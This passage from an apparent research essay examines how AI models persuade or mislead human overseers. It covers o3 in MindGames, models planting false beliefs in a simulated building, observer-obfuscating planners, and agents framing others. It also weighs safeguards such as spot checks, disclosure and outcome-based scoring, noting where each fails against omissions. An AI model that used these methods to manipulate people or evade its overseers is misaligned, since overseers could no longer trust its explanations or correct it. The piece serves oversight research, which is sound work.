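When o3 had to ask questions, it did no better against the program than someone revealing facts at random. It revealed about five facts per game to the program, when only two would help, and asked fewer questions than people did. Yet it persuaded about half of the human role-players while asking them an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

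So o3 must have persuaded people in some other way. People often volunteer what they want without being asked, and they may choose the persuader's preferred proposal when two seem equally good. In the games with real views, persuaders may also have changed what people cared about. The role-players' choices were practically never worse for them than the program's would have been, but they could still have done better with all the facts.

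The samples were small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers excluded 406 of the 835 games with human targets because the target's first choice didn't fit their values. When o3 could see $M^H$, its lead over people was statistically significant with every kind of target, but when it had to ask, the lead was not significant with human targets. The program was also an unusually unhelpful partner, which may have put o3 at a particular disadvantage.

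A system can therefore persuade people without an explicit $M^H$, and perhaps without reasoning much about their beliefs, so it is risky to treat the lack of a good $M^H$ as protection against manipulation. Still, seeing $M^H$ raised o3's success rate against the program from 6% to 65%. A developer who estimates an engineer's beliefs to help a language model explain itself better also gives the model the information that o3 was worst at finding out for itself.

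Newer language models are better at planning what others will believe. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave six of them a simulated building and asked them to make its occupants believe particular things by moving people and objects around. For instance, a model could make Anne believe that a clock is still in the cupboard by sending her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that required a false belief and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in just under half.

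Like people, all six language models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it isn't very reassuring, because they also note that the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable of the six. However, the simulated occupants went wherever they were told, and the language models could work out what each occupant had seen. The tasks therefore don't show that GPT-5 could have discovered a stranger's beliefs by asking, which o3 failed to do. They also don't show that GPT-5 would try to deceive anyone without being told to.

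The experiment does show that an agent can mislead people without telling them anything. Slater and colleagues give the example of an agent that frames another agent for its own misconduct by making some evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners that hide a robot's goal from an observer in a similar way. The planner uses a model of what the observer can see to choose a plan whose visible part fits at least $k$ different goals. If it also randomises which goal it pretends to pursue, the observer's chance of naming the real one is at most $1/k$, even if she knows the algorithm and can run it. An overseer who reads every explanation carefully could still miss this kind of manipulation.

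### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to have someone check each statement without relying on the agent. This catches both lies and honest mistakes, such as the outdated inventory file. Checking everything takes time, but even spot checks expose an agent that lies regularly. If each explanation has 20 statements, one of them false, and the engineer checks five at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the lie in any one explanation and a 94% chance of finding at least one lie over ten explanations. However, statement checks don't help against omissions, and every persuader in the 2025 version of MindGames would have passed them.

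The remedy for omissions is to disclose what the agent left out. In MindGames, complete disclosure always defeats the persuader, but partial disclosure protects much less. In every experiment, o3 stated more facts than the human persuaders did, and people found it at least as convincing. Complete disclosure is also long, and an agent can hide the one fact that matters in a long list. A two-sided explanation is shorter because it adds only the strongest objections to the plan, but someone has to choose those objections, and an agent that wants approval has a reason to choose weak ones.

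The overseer could give that choice to a separate program, controlled by the engineer, that holds $M^H$ and runs the search. The agent would give the program its whole task model. When several explanations are equally short, the program could pick the one that leaves her with the safest beliefs. For the Fetch robot, it would pick the MME that mentions the tucked arm. This arrangement also keeps $M^H$ from the agent, and that restriction would have removed most of o3's success against the strict target.

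This safeguard seems to be untested, and it has several weaknesses. The agent still writes the task model, so it can leave things out before the separate party sees it. The separate party also has to understand the task well enough to recognise an important omission. If that party is another language model trained for approval, it may choose explanations for the same bad reasons as the agent. The agent can also still talk to the engineer directly, unless every message goes through the separate party.

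The last safeguard changes what the agent gains from persuasion. Developers could score explanations by whether the overseer's verdict later proves correct, instead of by whether she agrees. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 20 are bad. One style of explanation convinces the overseer to approve all 100, while another helps her tell the good plans from the bad ones.

| | Convinces her every time | Helps her judge |
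|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved, out of 80 | 80 | 75 |
| Bad plans approved, out of 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Score for agreement | 100 | 83 |
| Score for correct verdicts | 80 | 87 |

Scoring by agreement rewards the first style, and scoring by correct verdicts rewards the second. But the second result, as with two-sided explanations, depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only 1% of the plans were bad, the first style would score higher even on correct verdicts, unless the developer counted an approved bad plan more than ten times as heavily as a rejected good one.

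Scoring by correct verdicts also does not discourage white lies. The teammate who is falsely told that the door is blocked correctly concludes that the winding route is best, so the lie receives a full score. To discourage such lies, the score would have to include her later decisions, such as whether she sends the next robot into the rubble.

The outcome may also come too late to be useful. A security hole in version 4 might cause no trouble for years. Liang and colleagues proposed simulating hindsight for training, which avoids the wait but makes the score depend on the simulation. Developers could also plant errors in tasks where they already know the answer. For plans that nobody can judge even afterwards, they would have no score to train on and would have to hope that what the agent learned from the other tasks carries over.
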